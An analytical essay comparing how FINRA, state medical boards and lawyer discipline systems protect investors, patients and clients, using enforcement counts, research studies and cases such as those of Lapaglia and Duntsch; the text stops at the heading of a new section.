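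The law firm Eversheds Sutherland keeps its own count of FINRA disciplinary actions, using FINRA's monthly disciplinary reports, news releases and online databases. It found 431 actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor, a trade news site. In 2015 the firm counted more than 1,300, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The count did rise between 2023 and 2024, from 453 to 552, as The Wealth Advisor reported.

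FINRA's total for 2024 was 730, or 178 more than the law firm's. FINRA includes minor rule violations and cases it resolves on behalf of stock exchanges, which probably explains much of the gap. Both totals rose by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024.

Brian Rubin, who helped write the Eversheds analysis, gives several reasons for the latest fall. He says the stock market did well, which tends to mean fewer complaints, there were fewer firms and brokers to discipline, and FINRA was settling more problems informally. A drop in firms and brokers can't explain much. The number of firms fell by only 2% in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*, and the number of registered representatives rose slightly, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth*.

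The SEC, a government agency, also brought 27% fewer stand-alone enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, according to CIO's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. The fall in FINRA enforcement therefore doesn't show that the industry's influence made FINRA more lenient.

Eversheds reported that fines, restitution and disgorgement together rose by 77%, from $87 million to $154 million. Fines would have fallen without a single $26 million fine against the brokerage Robinhood, but that fine is too small to explain a $67 million increase. With fines of $75 million and restitution of $15 million, disgorgement would have to be about $64 million, but FINRA puts it at $3.4 million for the year. Until someone reconciles those figures, the 77% increase is weak evidence of tougher enforcement.

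A second law firm, CSG Law, found a similar fall in the number of cases in 2025, but the fall was uneven. Actions against small firms rose by 27%, to 103, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire as actions against firms* (2026). CSG also reported that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% since 2020. FINRA disputes that figure and says the increase was much smaller. Small firms have long complained that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back. The counts are consistent with that complaint, but they could also mean that small firms are breaking more rules.

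None of these numbers measures protection. The count of formal actions leaves out the many investigations that FINRA says it resolves informally or closes without action. If FINRA persuades a firm to fix a problem and repay its customers without a formal case, investors may be better off even though the count goes down. Cases also vary greatly in how much they affect investors. In 2025 FINRA fined Goldman Sachs $1.4 million for misreporting 36.6 billion order events to the Consolidated Audit Trail. That counts as one action, as does barring a broker who has emptied a retiree's account.

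### How many brokers have a record

A better test is how often brokers harm customers and what happens to those brokers afterwards. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the BrokerCheck records of about 1.2 million people who had registered with FINRA at some time between 2005 and 2015. They call them all financial advisers, though the group includes every registered broker.

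BrokerCheck sorts the events on a person's record into 23 categories, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy, don't imply wrongdoing at work. Egan and colleagues counted six of them as misconduct:

- customer disputes that ended in a settlement
- customer disputes that ended in an award or judgment against the adviser
- final regulatory penalties
- final criminal cases
- final civil cases
- departures from a job after allegations of misconduct

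They left out pending complaints and complaints that the customer withdrew or the firm denied.

By this definition, 7.28% of advisers had at least one instance of misconduct on their record. In any given year, 0.6% of advisers had a new instance added. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000, but a few very large settlements raised the mean to about $550,000.

A firm may settle with a customer to avoid the cost of a dispute, so a settlement doesn't prove wrongdoing. But if most of these records came from bad luck or unreasonable customers, few advisers would have more than one. Egan and colleagues calculated that by chance alone, about 2% of advisers with a record would be repeat offenders. Among advisers who were still registered, the actual share was 27%. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The pattern held when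 the researchers compared advisers at the same firm in the same county and year, and when they counted only clear cases of dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorized trading.

Employers punished misconduct fairly often. Within a year, 48% of advisers with new misconduct had left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, only slightly below the 52% rate for other departing advisers. About three quarters of the offenders were therefore still working in the industry a year later. Many had moved to firms that employed more advisers with misconduct records and were less likely to fire them for repeat misconduct.

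These differences between firms were large and lasting. In 2015, almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Oppenheimer said it had since changed its leadership and invested in compliance. Misconduct was also more common at firms that serve ordinary retail customers, and in counties with older and less educated populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't know that BrokerCheck exists or can't interpret what it shows.

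FINRA's share of the blame is harder to judge. Only about one in six of the misconduct records came from a regulator's action, and roughly half came from customer disputes. FINRA suspended or barred about 700 people in 2015. About 3,900 people would have acquired a new misconduct record that year if the typical annual rate of 0.6% applied to the roughly 644,000 advisers then registered. Many of the 3,900 probably didn't deserve to lose their careers, and some of the 700 will have been punished for older conduct. Still, the gap suggests that FINRA leaves most of the response to employers, some of whom are willing to hire offenders.

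These figures are also a problematic basis for judging FINRA against other regulators. Egan and colleagues could count misconduct only because FINRA makes firms report it and publishes the results online. An industry with secret settlements and scattered records would look cleaner in a similar study. Egan and colleagues do compare advisers with doctors, and note that malpractice is about as common each year but much less concentrated, affecting more than half of all doctors at some point. But a malpractice claim often concerns an honest mistake, and the comparison doesn't show which profession has better discipline.

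### Erasing complaints from the record

BrokerCheck is less useful if records of past trouble are missing. Brokers can ask an arbitrator to remove a customer's complaint, a process called expungement. To grant the request, the arbitrator must find that the claim was factually impossible, clearly erroneous or false, or that the broker wasn't involved. According to FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022), expungement was supposed to be an extraordinary remedy.

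*Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that between 2007 and 2016 brokers made 6,660 requests to have allegations deleted from their records, equal to about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had made. Brokers succeeded in 4,575 of these requests. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

Honigsberg and Jacob found that brokers who had complaints erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, so the erased complaints contained information that a future customer would have wanted. If brokers had a high success rate only because they challenged the weakest complaints, those who won should have behaved about as well as anyone else afterwards. Arbitrators weren't choosing entirely at random, however, since an earlier version of *Deleting misconduct* reported that failed requests predicted future misconduct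 even more strongly than successful ones.

This still leaves open whether erasing a complaint makes a broker behave worse. Honigsberg and Jacob tested this using the way FINRA picks arbitrators. A computer draws a random list of candidates, and the two sides then strike names and rank the rest. Whether a broker gets a list of lenient or strict arbitrators is therefore random, so any later difference between the two groups should come from the expungement and not from the kind of broker who requests one.

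Brokers who won because of a lenient list went on to have about 0.31 more years with an allegation or an expunged complaint than those who lost because of a strict one. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. This may partly explain the increase, since a broker who keeps working has more chances to offend. A clean record also means a lighter penalty next time, because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely.

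The result is less damning than it first appears, because much of the increase consists of further complaints that arbitrators also agreed to erase, and some of those may have been baseless. The estimate also applies only to borderline cases, where a different arbitrator might have decided the other way, so it is weak evidence about complaints that any arbitrator would have removed.

Investors' lawyers report that expungement became more common after the period of the study. Their association, PIABA, counted 59 expungements in 2015 and 545 in 2018 (Welsch, 2021, *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records*). PIABA's count must leave out some types of case, since Honigsberg and Jacob found an average of more than 450 successful requests a year in the decade to 2016. FINRA tightened the rules in 2023, and the published results all come from the earlier system. When a broker brings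 a separate case just to clear a record, three specially trained arbitrators must now agree unanimously, and state securities regulators can object.

### Winning an award and not collecting it

An investor who loses money through a broker's misconduct usually can't sue in court, because the account agreement requires arbitration. FINRA runs the industry's main arbitration system. Michael Bixby of PIABA says investors win less than 30% of the time (Waddell, 2026, *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules*). This figure is a poor measure of fairness because firms have good reason to settle the claims they expect to lose, so the cases that reach a decision are probably weaker than average.

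A more serious failing is that some investors win awards and never get the money. FINRA can suspend a firm or broker who doesn't pay within thirty days. That is a strong threat to anyone who wants to stay in business, but it has no effect on a firm that has already closed or a broker who has left the industry. Small brokerages that don't hold customers' money can operate with very little capital, and FINRA doesn't generally require them to carry insurance against awards. The federal fund that protects customers of failed brokerages replaces missing cash and securities, but it doesn't cover losses from bad advice.

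Congress's audit office estimated in 2000 that investors had received nothing on about half of the awards they won in 1998. PIABA later found that about a third of the investors who won awards in 2013 had not been paid, and put the unpaid total at roughly $62 million. Both figures are old, and unpaid awards are a much smaller share of all claims because most claims settle before an award. But unpaid awards tend to fall on customers of the worst firms, who most need protection.

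PIABA has proposed a national pool to pay these investors, similar to the Clients' Security Board for lawyers' clients in Massachusetts. Careful firms would object to paying for careless ones, and a guaranteed fund might make some firms even less careful. FINRA could probably afford one, though. In 2025 it gave its member firms $150 million in rebates, more than twice PIABA's estimate of the unpaid awards from 2013.

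### The rule for high-risk firms

Since 2022, Rule 4111 has let FINRA put extra obligations on firms with unusually bad histories. Each year FINRA counts each firm's disciplinary cases, customer awards, dismissals after allegations and similar events, along with the number of its brokers who came from firms FINRA had expelled. It compares the totals with thresholds for firms of similar size. If a firm exceeds them, FINRA's staff check whether the totals are misleading.

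A firm that FINRA flags for the first time can then avoid restrictions by dismissing enough of the brokers with records to get back under the threshold. It can't rehire them for a year. If it doesn't take this option, or is still too risky, FINRA can order it to deposit cash or securities in an account it can't draw on without FINRA's permission, and can also impose other conditions on its business. The firm can argue that the deposit is too high and ask for an expedited hearing. The deposit gives the firm a reason to improve, and FINRA can generally refuse to release it while investors have unpaid awards.

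This is a sensible response to the firms that Egan and colleagues described, which keep hiring people whom others have dismissed. But it doesn't create a fund for all unpaid investors, because it affects only the firms that FINRA identifies in time. Another weakness is that a firm can make itself safer by dismissing brokers, who may then move to other firms.

The best evidence on where they go covers the period before the rule took effect. FINRA published a proposal on high-risk brokers in 2018 and the proposal that became Rule 4111 in 2019. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) found that these proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's system. For comparison, the study counted 4,062 high-risk brokers in 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *Where do bad brokers work and live?* (2025). So FINRA has considerable power to get such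 people out of brokerage when it tries. But most of them stayed in financial services, and 98% were registered with state insurance regulators at the time of the study.

### Moving to insurance

Many brokers can move easily into insurance because they already have the license. Of everyone who left FINRA's system, for any reason, 79% had an insurance registration at the time. Someone who has lost the right to sell stocks can still sell many kinds of annuity, which are contracts that typically turn a customer's savings into later income. To a retiree, this can look like much the same service from the same person. The states regulate that business, and FINRA has no authority over it.

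*Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) found that a little over a third of people who left brokerage remained under at least one other regulator. Advisers were significantly more likely to switch after serious misconduct, and those with serious records disproportionately ended up in insurance. Over 16% of the former FINRA registrants working in insurance had a record of misconduct, and almost 12% had a serious one, according to *Investors beware*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

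In the 2025 study, Honigsberg and colleagues found little support for the idea that a move to insurance protects customers by giving dishonest people fewer opportunities for misconduct. More than 90% of the people who moved kept licenses to sell annuities, and those who had committed misconduct under FINRA continued to have high rates of it in insurance.

Adam Gana, then PIABA's president, concluded that enforcement by FINRA "does not remove bad actors from financial services" (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). That is true of many people in the study, but it is a harsh judgment of FINRA, a private body with no authority over insurance, which Congress left to the states. State regulators or legislators could refuse an insurance license to anyone whom FINRA has barred, or at least examine such applicants more closely. They may be reluctant, since Honigsberg and colleagues also found that more than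 one in ten of the state legislators who oversee insurance regulation sell insurance or used to.

Still, the research gives reason to doubt that every departure from brokerage protects investors. The 187 bars FINRA imposed in 2025 stopped those brokers from doing securities business with the public, but whether the bars also prevented bad financial advice depends on where the brokers went next.

### FINRA's defense

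The case for FINRA starts with how much supervision it does. In 2025 it conducted 970 routine examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 other examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns. Its systems processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day. It also referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement, so some of the people it caught don't appear in its own disciplinary totals.

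Supervision on this scale should deter some misconduct, because brokers know that someone may read their messages and check their trades. But the number of examinations doesn't measure how many customers FINRA saves from loss, because an examiner who finds nothing may have visited an honest firm or missed misconduct at a dishonest one.

FINRA also cites BrokerCheck, its public database of brokers' records, as a protection for investors, and the evidence mostly supports this. The records predict future misconduct well, so a customer who looked up brokers and avoided any with a history of misconduct would cut the risk considerably. But the people who would benefit most seem least likely to look. FINRA could do more for them by acting on the records itself, as it does under Rule 4111, than by publishing them.

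The records could also become less informative. In March 2026 FINRA asked for comments on ideas for changing arbitration. One was to let firms explain a broker's departure by choosing from a menu instead of writing what happened. Firms want this because brokers sometimes sue them for defamation. Bixby called the whole package the industry's "wish list" and especially criticized possible limits on punitive damages. Rubin said it addressed issues that one side or both had complained about for years.

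FINRA says it prioritizes restitution for harmed customers, but the amounts it orders are small next to what customers recover for themselves. Egan and colleagues found that settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year between 2005 and 2015, whereas FINRA's restitution orders from 2020 to 2025 never exceeded $47 million in a year. The comparison is a little unfair to FINRA, because firms often repay customers before it orders them to, sometimes hoping for a lighter penalty. Even so, an investor who has lost money will usually do better by bringing a claim than by waiting for FINRA to discipline the broker.

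All of these studies cover a market that FINRA already polices. They can show that some offenders go uncaught, but not how many people never offend because they fear losing their registration, or whether a government agency with the same budget would catch more of the offenders. Until 1983, brokerages could opt to be regulated directly by the SEC. Those that did would have made a useful comparison, but the option ended long before anyone could search brokers' records online to compare how the two groups' customers had fared.

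## How well do medical boards protect patients?

Medical boards often let doctors keep practicing after finding that they committed serious misconduct. Boards have also never acted against nearly half of the doctors whom hospitals reported after restricting or ending their right to treat patients there. But researchers have mostly counted penalties, and there is little evidence on whether those penalties protect patients from harm.

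### Five years of decisions in Tennessee

Allensworth and Gallagher collected the names of doctors whom the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners publicly disciplined between 2016 and 2020, and read the orders in the state's online database. They coded each case by hand according to the allegation: a criminal conviction, misuse of drugs or alcohol, malpractice, fraud, improper prescribing or sexual misconduct. A case could fall into several categories, as when a doctor traded prescriptions for sex.

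A penalty counted as severe if it stopped the doctor from practicing, even temporarily. Suspension, revocation, surrender of the license and retirement qualified, while fines, reprimands, courses and probation did not. Of the 264 cases, 56% ended in a severe penalty. The share was 67% for sexual misconduct and 63% for fraud. The board was most lenient with doctors who prescribed improperly, letting almost two thirds of them keep practicing in a period when more than 10,000 Tennesseans died of drug overdoses.

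The word "severe" makes the board sound stricter than it was. A suspended doctor can return, American boards almost always allow a doctor to seek reinstatement after a revocation, and a doctor who retires avoids a public hearing. Only 33% of the sexual misconduct cases led to a revocation of any kind. There were at most 50 such cases, so a few different decisions would have changed that figure noticeably.

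The study covers only complaints that led to public discipline. Allensworth and Gallagher cite research suggesting that only about 2% of complaints against doctors do, and that boards take eight private actions, such as warning letters, for every public one. Many complaints are surely weak, but a board has little reason to send a warning about one it considers baseless. Some of the most lenient decisions are therefore probably ones the study couldn't cover.

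Boards can also be slow. The Tennessee board took three years to act against a doctor whose overprescribing probably led to the deaths of five patients in a single year, and he had a clean license the whole time. A journalist found that Florida's medical board took an average of 434 days to resolve a case.

### The case of Michael Lapaglia

Supervisors of Michael Lapaglia, a doctor training in North Carolina, said he had an inappropriate personal relationship with a hospitalized sixteen-year-old. He ignored the state medical board's questions and let his license lapse. In 2010, as an emergency room doctor, he used medication to paralyze suspected drug dealers at the request of the police, to allow internal searches without consent or a warrant. A federal appeals court called one search "so unreasonable as to shock the conscience."

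In 2014 Lapaglia pleaded no contest to Tennessee charges of dealing marijuana and prescription drugs from his home. He was also addicted to sedatives. The Tennessee board put him on probation, ordered him into treatment and made him give up his authority to prescribe controlled drugs. While on probation, he started a business with another doctor, who could still prescribe. The business had no office, only a prescription pad with the partner's name on it. Lapaglia sold prescriptions for $300 in cash, at least once in a McDonald's parking lot, and when he ran out of the ones the partner had signed in advance, he forged the signature.

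Lapaglia pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, and the board suspended his license. In July 2019 a panel of three, including two practicing doctors, met to decide whether to restore it. The lawyer presenting the case against him told the panel that he "did something that was dumb". The panel had copies of the state and federal judgments but didn't appear to read them, and nobody corrected Lapaglia when he said no one had ever accused him of trafficking in narcotics.

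Stephen Loyd, the new member on his second day, led the deliberations without a copy of the rules. He hoped he was "a good judge of a heart" and thought Lapaglia had a good one. The panel returned Lapaglia's license with fewer restrictions than he had been under when he started selling the prescriptions. Lapaglia later served a federal prison sentence.

The panel believed it was giving Lapaglia a third chance, but Allensworth and Gallagher count it as his fifth. Nobody had told the panel about the teenager or the forced searches, although North Carolina's disciplinary records are public and easy to search.

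### Sympathy or lack of training?

Allensworth and Gallagher blame such decisions on board members' sympathy for colleagues and their having little training in weighing evidence or choosing a penalty. The Tennessee data can't show how much each cause contributes, because the board had both problems throughout the five years.

The two causes should lead to different mistakes, though. Members who only lacked training would sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too lenient, whereas sympathy would make them too lenient. Nearly all the mistakes in the study are lenient, which suggests sympathy is the cause. But Allensworth and Gallagher set out to test for leniency, and their coding has no category for doctors the board punished too severely.

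Neither cause fully explains the Lapaglia hearing. The lawyer who presented the case had legal training and wasn't judging a colleague, yet he was as gentle as the panel. Perhaps he expected the doctors to be lenient and saw no point in pressing them. The North Carolina record was missing because of a failure in the investigation, and without that record, experienced judges might have made the same mistake.

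Doctors may also be lenient because they are used to treating people. In 1980 the American Medical Association published a model that attributed misconduct to doctors being "dated" in their knowledge, "disabled" by addiction, "duped" by patients, or "dishonest". The first three suggest education or treatment, not removal. Tennessee's nursing board once ordered only further education for a nurse whom prosecutors called the state's top prescriber of controlled drugs. She had prescribed one patient the equivalent of 51 pills a day. Allensworth and Gallagher consider this habit of seeing misconduct as something to treat a form of bias, but a board member could have it without any loyalty to the accused.

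Some evidence counts against the view that medical expertise matters little because cases about competence are rare. The North Carolina Medical Board opened a record 3,938 cases in 2025, and the main allegation in just over half of them was substandard care, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Quality of care was also the leading reason for the board's penalties. A panel would still need doctors, or expert witnesses, to judge many of those cases.

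To separate the effects of training and guidance from those of membership, a state could train some panels and give them written guidance on penalties without changing their members, and add more non-doctors to other panels. The only study to compare boards with different shares of public members found no strong effect on how often they disciplined doctors, but doctors held the majority on nearly all of those boards.

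Oregon adopted written disciplinary guidelines in April 2025, and the Oregon Medical Board found that all 24 of its actions from July 2025 to April 2026 were consistent with them. But the board was reviewing its own work, and all 24 actions were negotiated agreements. A better test would compare the penalties with those for similar conduct before the guidelines, or have outsiders judge cases from both periods without knowing which period each came from.

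### Doctors disciplined for sexual misconduct

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, a newspaper, investigated how medical boards treat doctors who sexually abuse patients or commit other sexual misconduct. It found about 2,400 doctors nationwide whom boards had disciplined for sexual misconduct, and half of them were still in practice. Georgia's board had let two thirds of such doctors remain in practice.

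These figures are alarming, but sexual misconduct ranges from assault to personal text messages. In *State Medical Boards Self-Examination*, Haley and Fisher (2015) reviewed the Oregon board's decisions from 2009 to 2012. Staff sent the board 48 cases of alleged sexual misconduct with patients, most of them against doctors. Fourteen ended with the professional losing or giving up the license, and thirteen with a confidential letter of concern. In sixteen cases the accused had to stop practicing at the start of the investigation, which is an important protection because investigations can take a long time.

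Haley, who was the Oregon board's executive director, and Fisher examined whether the board treated similar cases alike, and found that it mostly did. But a board can be consistent and still be too lenient. In one case, the board sent a letter to a professional who had hugged patients inappropriately. When the behavior continued, the board required chaperones and a course on boundaries. Haley and Fisher present this as a reasonable progression, but it also shows that the letter failed to protect later patients.

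Restrictions that let a doctor keep working can fail too. Boards often require a chaperone in the examination room, or bar a doctor from seeing the kind of patient he abused. Allensworth and Gallagher describe one doctor who was no longer allowed to treat women and then abused men.

McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026) report that their earlier work with medical boards produced 56 recommendations for protecting the public from egregious wrongdoing by doctors, but that boards have not adopted them on a national scale. In response, the researchers ran a workshop at the boards' 2024 national meeting to help members and staff plan the changes.

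### Ranking the state boards

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, regularly ranks medical boards by how often they take serious disciplinary action. Its *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024) uses reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank to calculate each board's average number of serious actions a year over the three years, per 1,000 doctors it licensed in 2022. Ohio's board averaged 96.67 serious actions a year against 53,110 doctors, or 1.82 per 1,000.

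Oshel and Steinbrook counted an action as serious if it clearly affected the doctor's ability to practice, such as revocation, suspension or restriction of the license, or its surrender during an investigation. They didn't count probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable. They also left out boards with fewer than 5,000 doctors, since one or two cases could change such a board's rank. Some of the remaining 54 boards appear below.

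| Rank | Board | Serious actions a year | Doctors licensed | Rate per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ohio | 96.7 | 53,110 | 1.82 |
| 3 | Wisconsin | 48.0 | 32,165 | 1.49 |
| 12 | New York | 110.0 | 107,789 | 1.02 |
| 17 | Texas | 82.3 | 96,058 | 0.86 |
| 22 | Tennessee (MDs only) | 19.7 | 25,562 | 0.77 |
| 24 | California (MDs only) | 113.3 | 155,684 | 0.73 |
| 52 | Pennsylvania (MDs only) | 14.3 | 55,824 | 0.26 |
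| 53 | Georgia | 10.0 | 41,659 | 0.24 |
| 54 | Indiana | 5.3 | 32,017 | 0.17 |

Forty boards had less than half Ohio's rate. Nationally, serious actions fell from 1,489 in 2017 to 1,196 in 2023, while the number of doctors grew. The pandemic may have contributed by reducing complaints or delaying investigations.

Oshel and Steinbrook argue that doctors are no worse in one state than in another, so the differences must come from the boards. That is convincing for Ohio and Indiana, because they are neighbors and it is hard to believe that Ohio's doctors behave eleven times as badly. It is less convincing for smaller gaps, which could reflect differences in how doctors behave. Illegal opioid prescribing was much more common in some places than in others, and it produced many disciplinary cases.

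A board's rate also depends on what hospitals and other states do. Of the 33 orders in the Texas Medical Board's *TMB Disciplines 33 Physicians at March Meeting* (2025), 12 followed a hospital's peer review or another state's action, as did seven of the 21 orders announced in August (Texas Medical Board, 2025). If a doctor is licensed in five states, one offense can therefore add a serious action to each of the five boards' totals.

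A more basic problem is that the sources disagree about Pennsylvania. According to the Data Bank, the state's main medical board took no serious actions in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook found this alarming and checked with the Data Bank, which confirmed that the board had reported none. But the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 5 revocations, 17 suspensions and 11 voluntary surrenders by that board in the same year.

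| Pennsylvania's main medical board | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious actions in the Data Bank | 30 | 13 | 0 |
| Revocations, suspensions and surrenders in the state's own count | 61 | 29 | 33 |

Pennsylvania's count may include physician assistants and others the board licenses, and one case can bring more than one penalty. Still, if every penalty had been a separate case against a doctor, the state's rate would have been 0.73, the same as California's, instead of 0.26. Its low rank may be due as much to missing reports as to lenient decisions. Missing reports are also dangerous, because hospitals and other states rely on the Data Bank to learn about a doctor's past.

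According to The Hospitalist, Oshel also blames the differences on physicians' domination of the boards and on inadequate budgets. We can't use the ranking to test the first explanation, because doctors dominate nearly every board, including Ohio's. Rhode Island is the only state whose law does not give medical professionals a majority on the board. When Oshel and Steinbrook recalculated the 2019–2021 ranking to include osteopathic boards, Rhode Island's board came 14th. It came 39th for 2021–2023, but it took only a few serious actions a year, so we can't conclude much from either rank.

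### The boards' objection

The FSMB, the boards' national association, has long asked people not to make such comparisons. Its chief executive, Humayun Chaudhry, warned that boards differ greatly in funding, staff, legal constraints and independence, HealthLeaders reported.

I.M. Matters' *States' medical boards increased disciplinary actions in 2009* (2010) explained that boards vary in composition, funding, size and the level of proof they require, so the figures are most useful for following one state over time. Boards seem to object less to rankings when they rank well. After an earlier edition ranked Wisconsin eighth, the chair of its board called the ranking "an important measurement", according to the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients*.

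Differences in funding and law may excuse a board's members, but they don't make its patients safer. A better objection is that the rate of discipline doesn't measure safety. A board that screens applicants carefully and corrects problems early might have few doctors to suspend, and a board with a high rate might have more misconduct to deal with.

The totals also depend heavily on what people count. The FSMB recorded 5,721 actions in 2009. MDLinx's *Top disciplinary actions taken by medical boards* puts the FSMB's 2017 total at 8,813, almost six times the number of serious actions that Oshel and Steinbrook counted for that year. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* doesn't cover penalties, but it reports that boards issued a record 146,000 licenses in 2024, so they have a growing number of doctors to watch.

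### Hospitals, certifiers and insurers

Private organizations also police doctors. In hospital peer review, doctors examine a colleague's cases, and the hospital can then restrict or end the colleague's privileges (permission to treat patients there). A specialty board can withdraw its certificate. Health insurers can drop a doctor from their networks, and malpractice insurers can raise the price of coverage or refuse it.

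These organizations can act without proving a case at a public hearing, and losing hospital privileges can end a surgeon's career. But each protects mainly its own patients, customers or reputation. They also depend on medical boards for information, so a board's failure to act can mislead all of them. A doctor whom hospitals and insurers reject may end up working in a prison or a cash-only practice, where patients have less choice and fewer colleagues are watching.

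The case of Christopher Duntsch, a Texas neurosurgeon, shows how a hospital can get rid of a dangerous surgeon and still leave patients at the next hospital at risk. His first hospital reviewed his work in early 2012, after an operation left a friend of his paralyzed, and briefly kept him from operating. When he returned, another patient bled to death. He resigned that spring with a letter saying he was under no restrictions. A second hospital gave him temporary privileges, and within days one patient died and he maimed another. He left that hospital too and went on operating elsewhere.

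Hospitals must report a doctor to the Data Bank if they restrict privileges for more than thirty days, or if the doctor resigns while under investigation. The first hospital had kept Duntsch from operating for a shorter period and treated his resignation as voluntary, so it didn't report him. The second didn't report him either. Other surgeons complained to the Texas Medical Board in the summer of 2012, but the board didn't suspend his license until June 2013. A jury convicted him in 2017, and he received a life sentence.

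A doctor who resigns quietly keeps a clean record, and the hospital avoids the risk of being sued over a lost career. Oshel and Steinbrook say that hospitals are known to time resignations just before an investigation opens or just after it closes. They want the Data Bank to have the power to audit hospitals and impose severe penalties for failing to file reports.

Malpractice payments can also go unreported. Under the "corporate shield" loophole, some payments made for doctors employed by a hospital or health system never appear under the doctor's name. Only payments that follow a written demand are reportable, so insurers can also avoid a report by encouraging a patient not to put a claim in writing.

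Even when hospitals report doctors, boards often take no action. Since 1990, hospitals and similar organizations have reported restrictions lasting more than thirty days on 17,054 doctors. Medical boards have taken action, even a reprimand, against only 51.8% of them. Boards have acted against 54.1% of the 933 doctors in this group whom their peers had judged an immediate threat to health or safety. Recent cases that may still have been open can't explain most of this gap, which built up over three decades.

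These figures cast some doubt on the idea that doctors can't judge colleagues harshly, because doctors largely run hospital peer review too, and they restricted thousands of colleagues against whom the boards then took no action. A hospital may have to pay for a bad surgeon's next mistake, which gives it a reason to act that a medical board lacks. But 17,054 doctors is only about 500 a year nationwide, and nobody knows how many others resigned quietly, as Duntsch did.

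Boards could also make more use of the reports they can get. The Data Bank will send a board any new report on a doctor within 24 hours, for $2.50 per doctor per year. In 2023, 32 boards had no doctors enrolled in this service, and seven of the boards that made little or no use of it didn't look up individual doctors either. Texas and New Jersey have since required their boards to check the Data Bank.

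### What would show that discipline reduces harm?

A convincing study would have to measure injuries to patients separately from discipline, for example by counting surgical complications, overdoses or confirmed reports of abuse. It would also have to compare similar doctors whom boards treated differently. None of the studies above does both.

The closest evidence is about repeat offenders. Allensworth and Gallagher cite a national study which found that doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe penalty were more than twenty times as likely to be disciplined again as doctors with no record were to be disciplined for the first time. This is a good reason to watch them closely, but it doesn't show what the first penalty achieved. These doctors might have offended even more without it, and boards are more likely to notice violations by someone already on probation.

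Researchers could make a fairer comparison if a state assigned cases to hearing panels at random. Some panels would be stricter than others, and researchers could follow the patients of doctors who drew strict or lenient panels. Honigsberg and Jacob used the random selection of arbitrators in this way to study brokers. Researchers studying doctors would have to follow them across state lines and check whether patients in places with few doctors went without care after a suspension.

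Researchers could also study the new laws on checking the Data Bank by comparing patient injuries in Texas and New Jersey, before and after the laws took effect, with those in similar states without such laws. The comparison needs to use injuries because a rise in suspensions would show that the boards were using the information, but not that patients were safer.

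## How well does lawyer discipline protect clients?

State disciplinary systems suspend or disbar up to about 2,000 American lawyers a year, but California's system let one lawyer escape public discipline through four decades of complaints. Most complaints against lawyers lead to no discipline. Many are about conduct the rules don't cover or are impossible to prove, but audits in California found that the state bar had also closed some strong cases.

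### How complaints thin out

In 2018, agencies in 45 states and the District of Columbia received 83,073 complaints and publicly disciplined 2,872 lawyers, according to Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*. That is one lawyer for every 29 complaints and 0.23% of the practicing lawyers in those places. The agencies and courts suspended 1,374 lawyers and disbarred 631. Most of the others received a reprimand or a similar sanction.

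The most recent national count appears to be the ABA's for 2019, when 2,308 lawyers were disciplined, according to the Federalist Society's *Profile of the Legal Profession*. That number is lower than an earlier count, but some states don't report every year, so it is weak evidence that discipline actually fell.

An older ABA survey gives more detail about what happens to complaints. In 2003 agencies had about 152,000 complaints to handle, including those left over from the year before. They dismissed more than 62,000 at the outset because they lacked jurisdiction or the facts alleged would not have been misconduct, according to LawNext's *More than 6,200 Lawyers Sanctioned* (2005). A client who lost a case or resents a bill may have a real grievance even if the lawyer broke no rule. The agencies dismissed another 45,000 after investigating them.

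The California State Auditor's *The State Bar of California's Attorney Discipline Process* (2022) covers more than 221,000 cases that the state bar closed between January 2010 and November 2021.

| Where the case ended | Share of California cases |
|---|---|
| Intake, before any investigation | 64.5% |
| Investigation | 22.2% |
| Preparation of charges | 6.2% |
| Hearing, without discipline | 1.8% |
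| Formal discipline | 5.3% |

Virginia's smaller system has a similar pattern. Its bar received 3,113 complaints in the 2022 fiscal year and assigned 473 of them to its disciplinary lawyers, according to Sands Anderson's *Statistics on Virginia's Discipline of Lawyers Fiscal Years 2020-2022* (2022). About three quarters of those 473 were dismissed, 38 ended in private discipline, and 71 ended in public discipline, including 19 revocations.

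We can't tell from these numbers how many of the dismissed complaints were true. The differences in discipline rates between states are as hard to explain as they are for medical boards. In 2018, Nevada publicly disciplined 0.78% of its lawyers and Oklahoma 0.09%.

### The Clark and McKay reports

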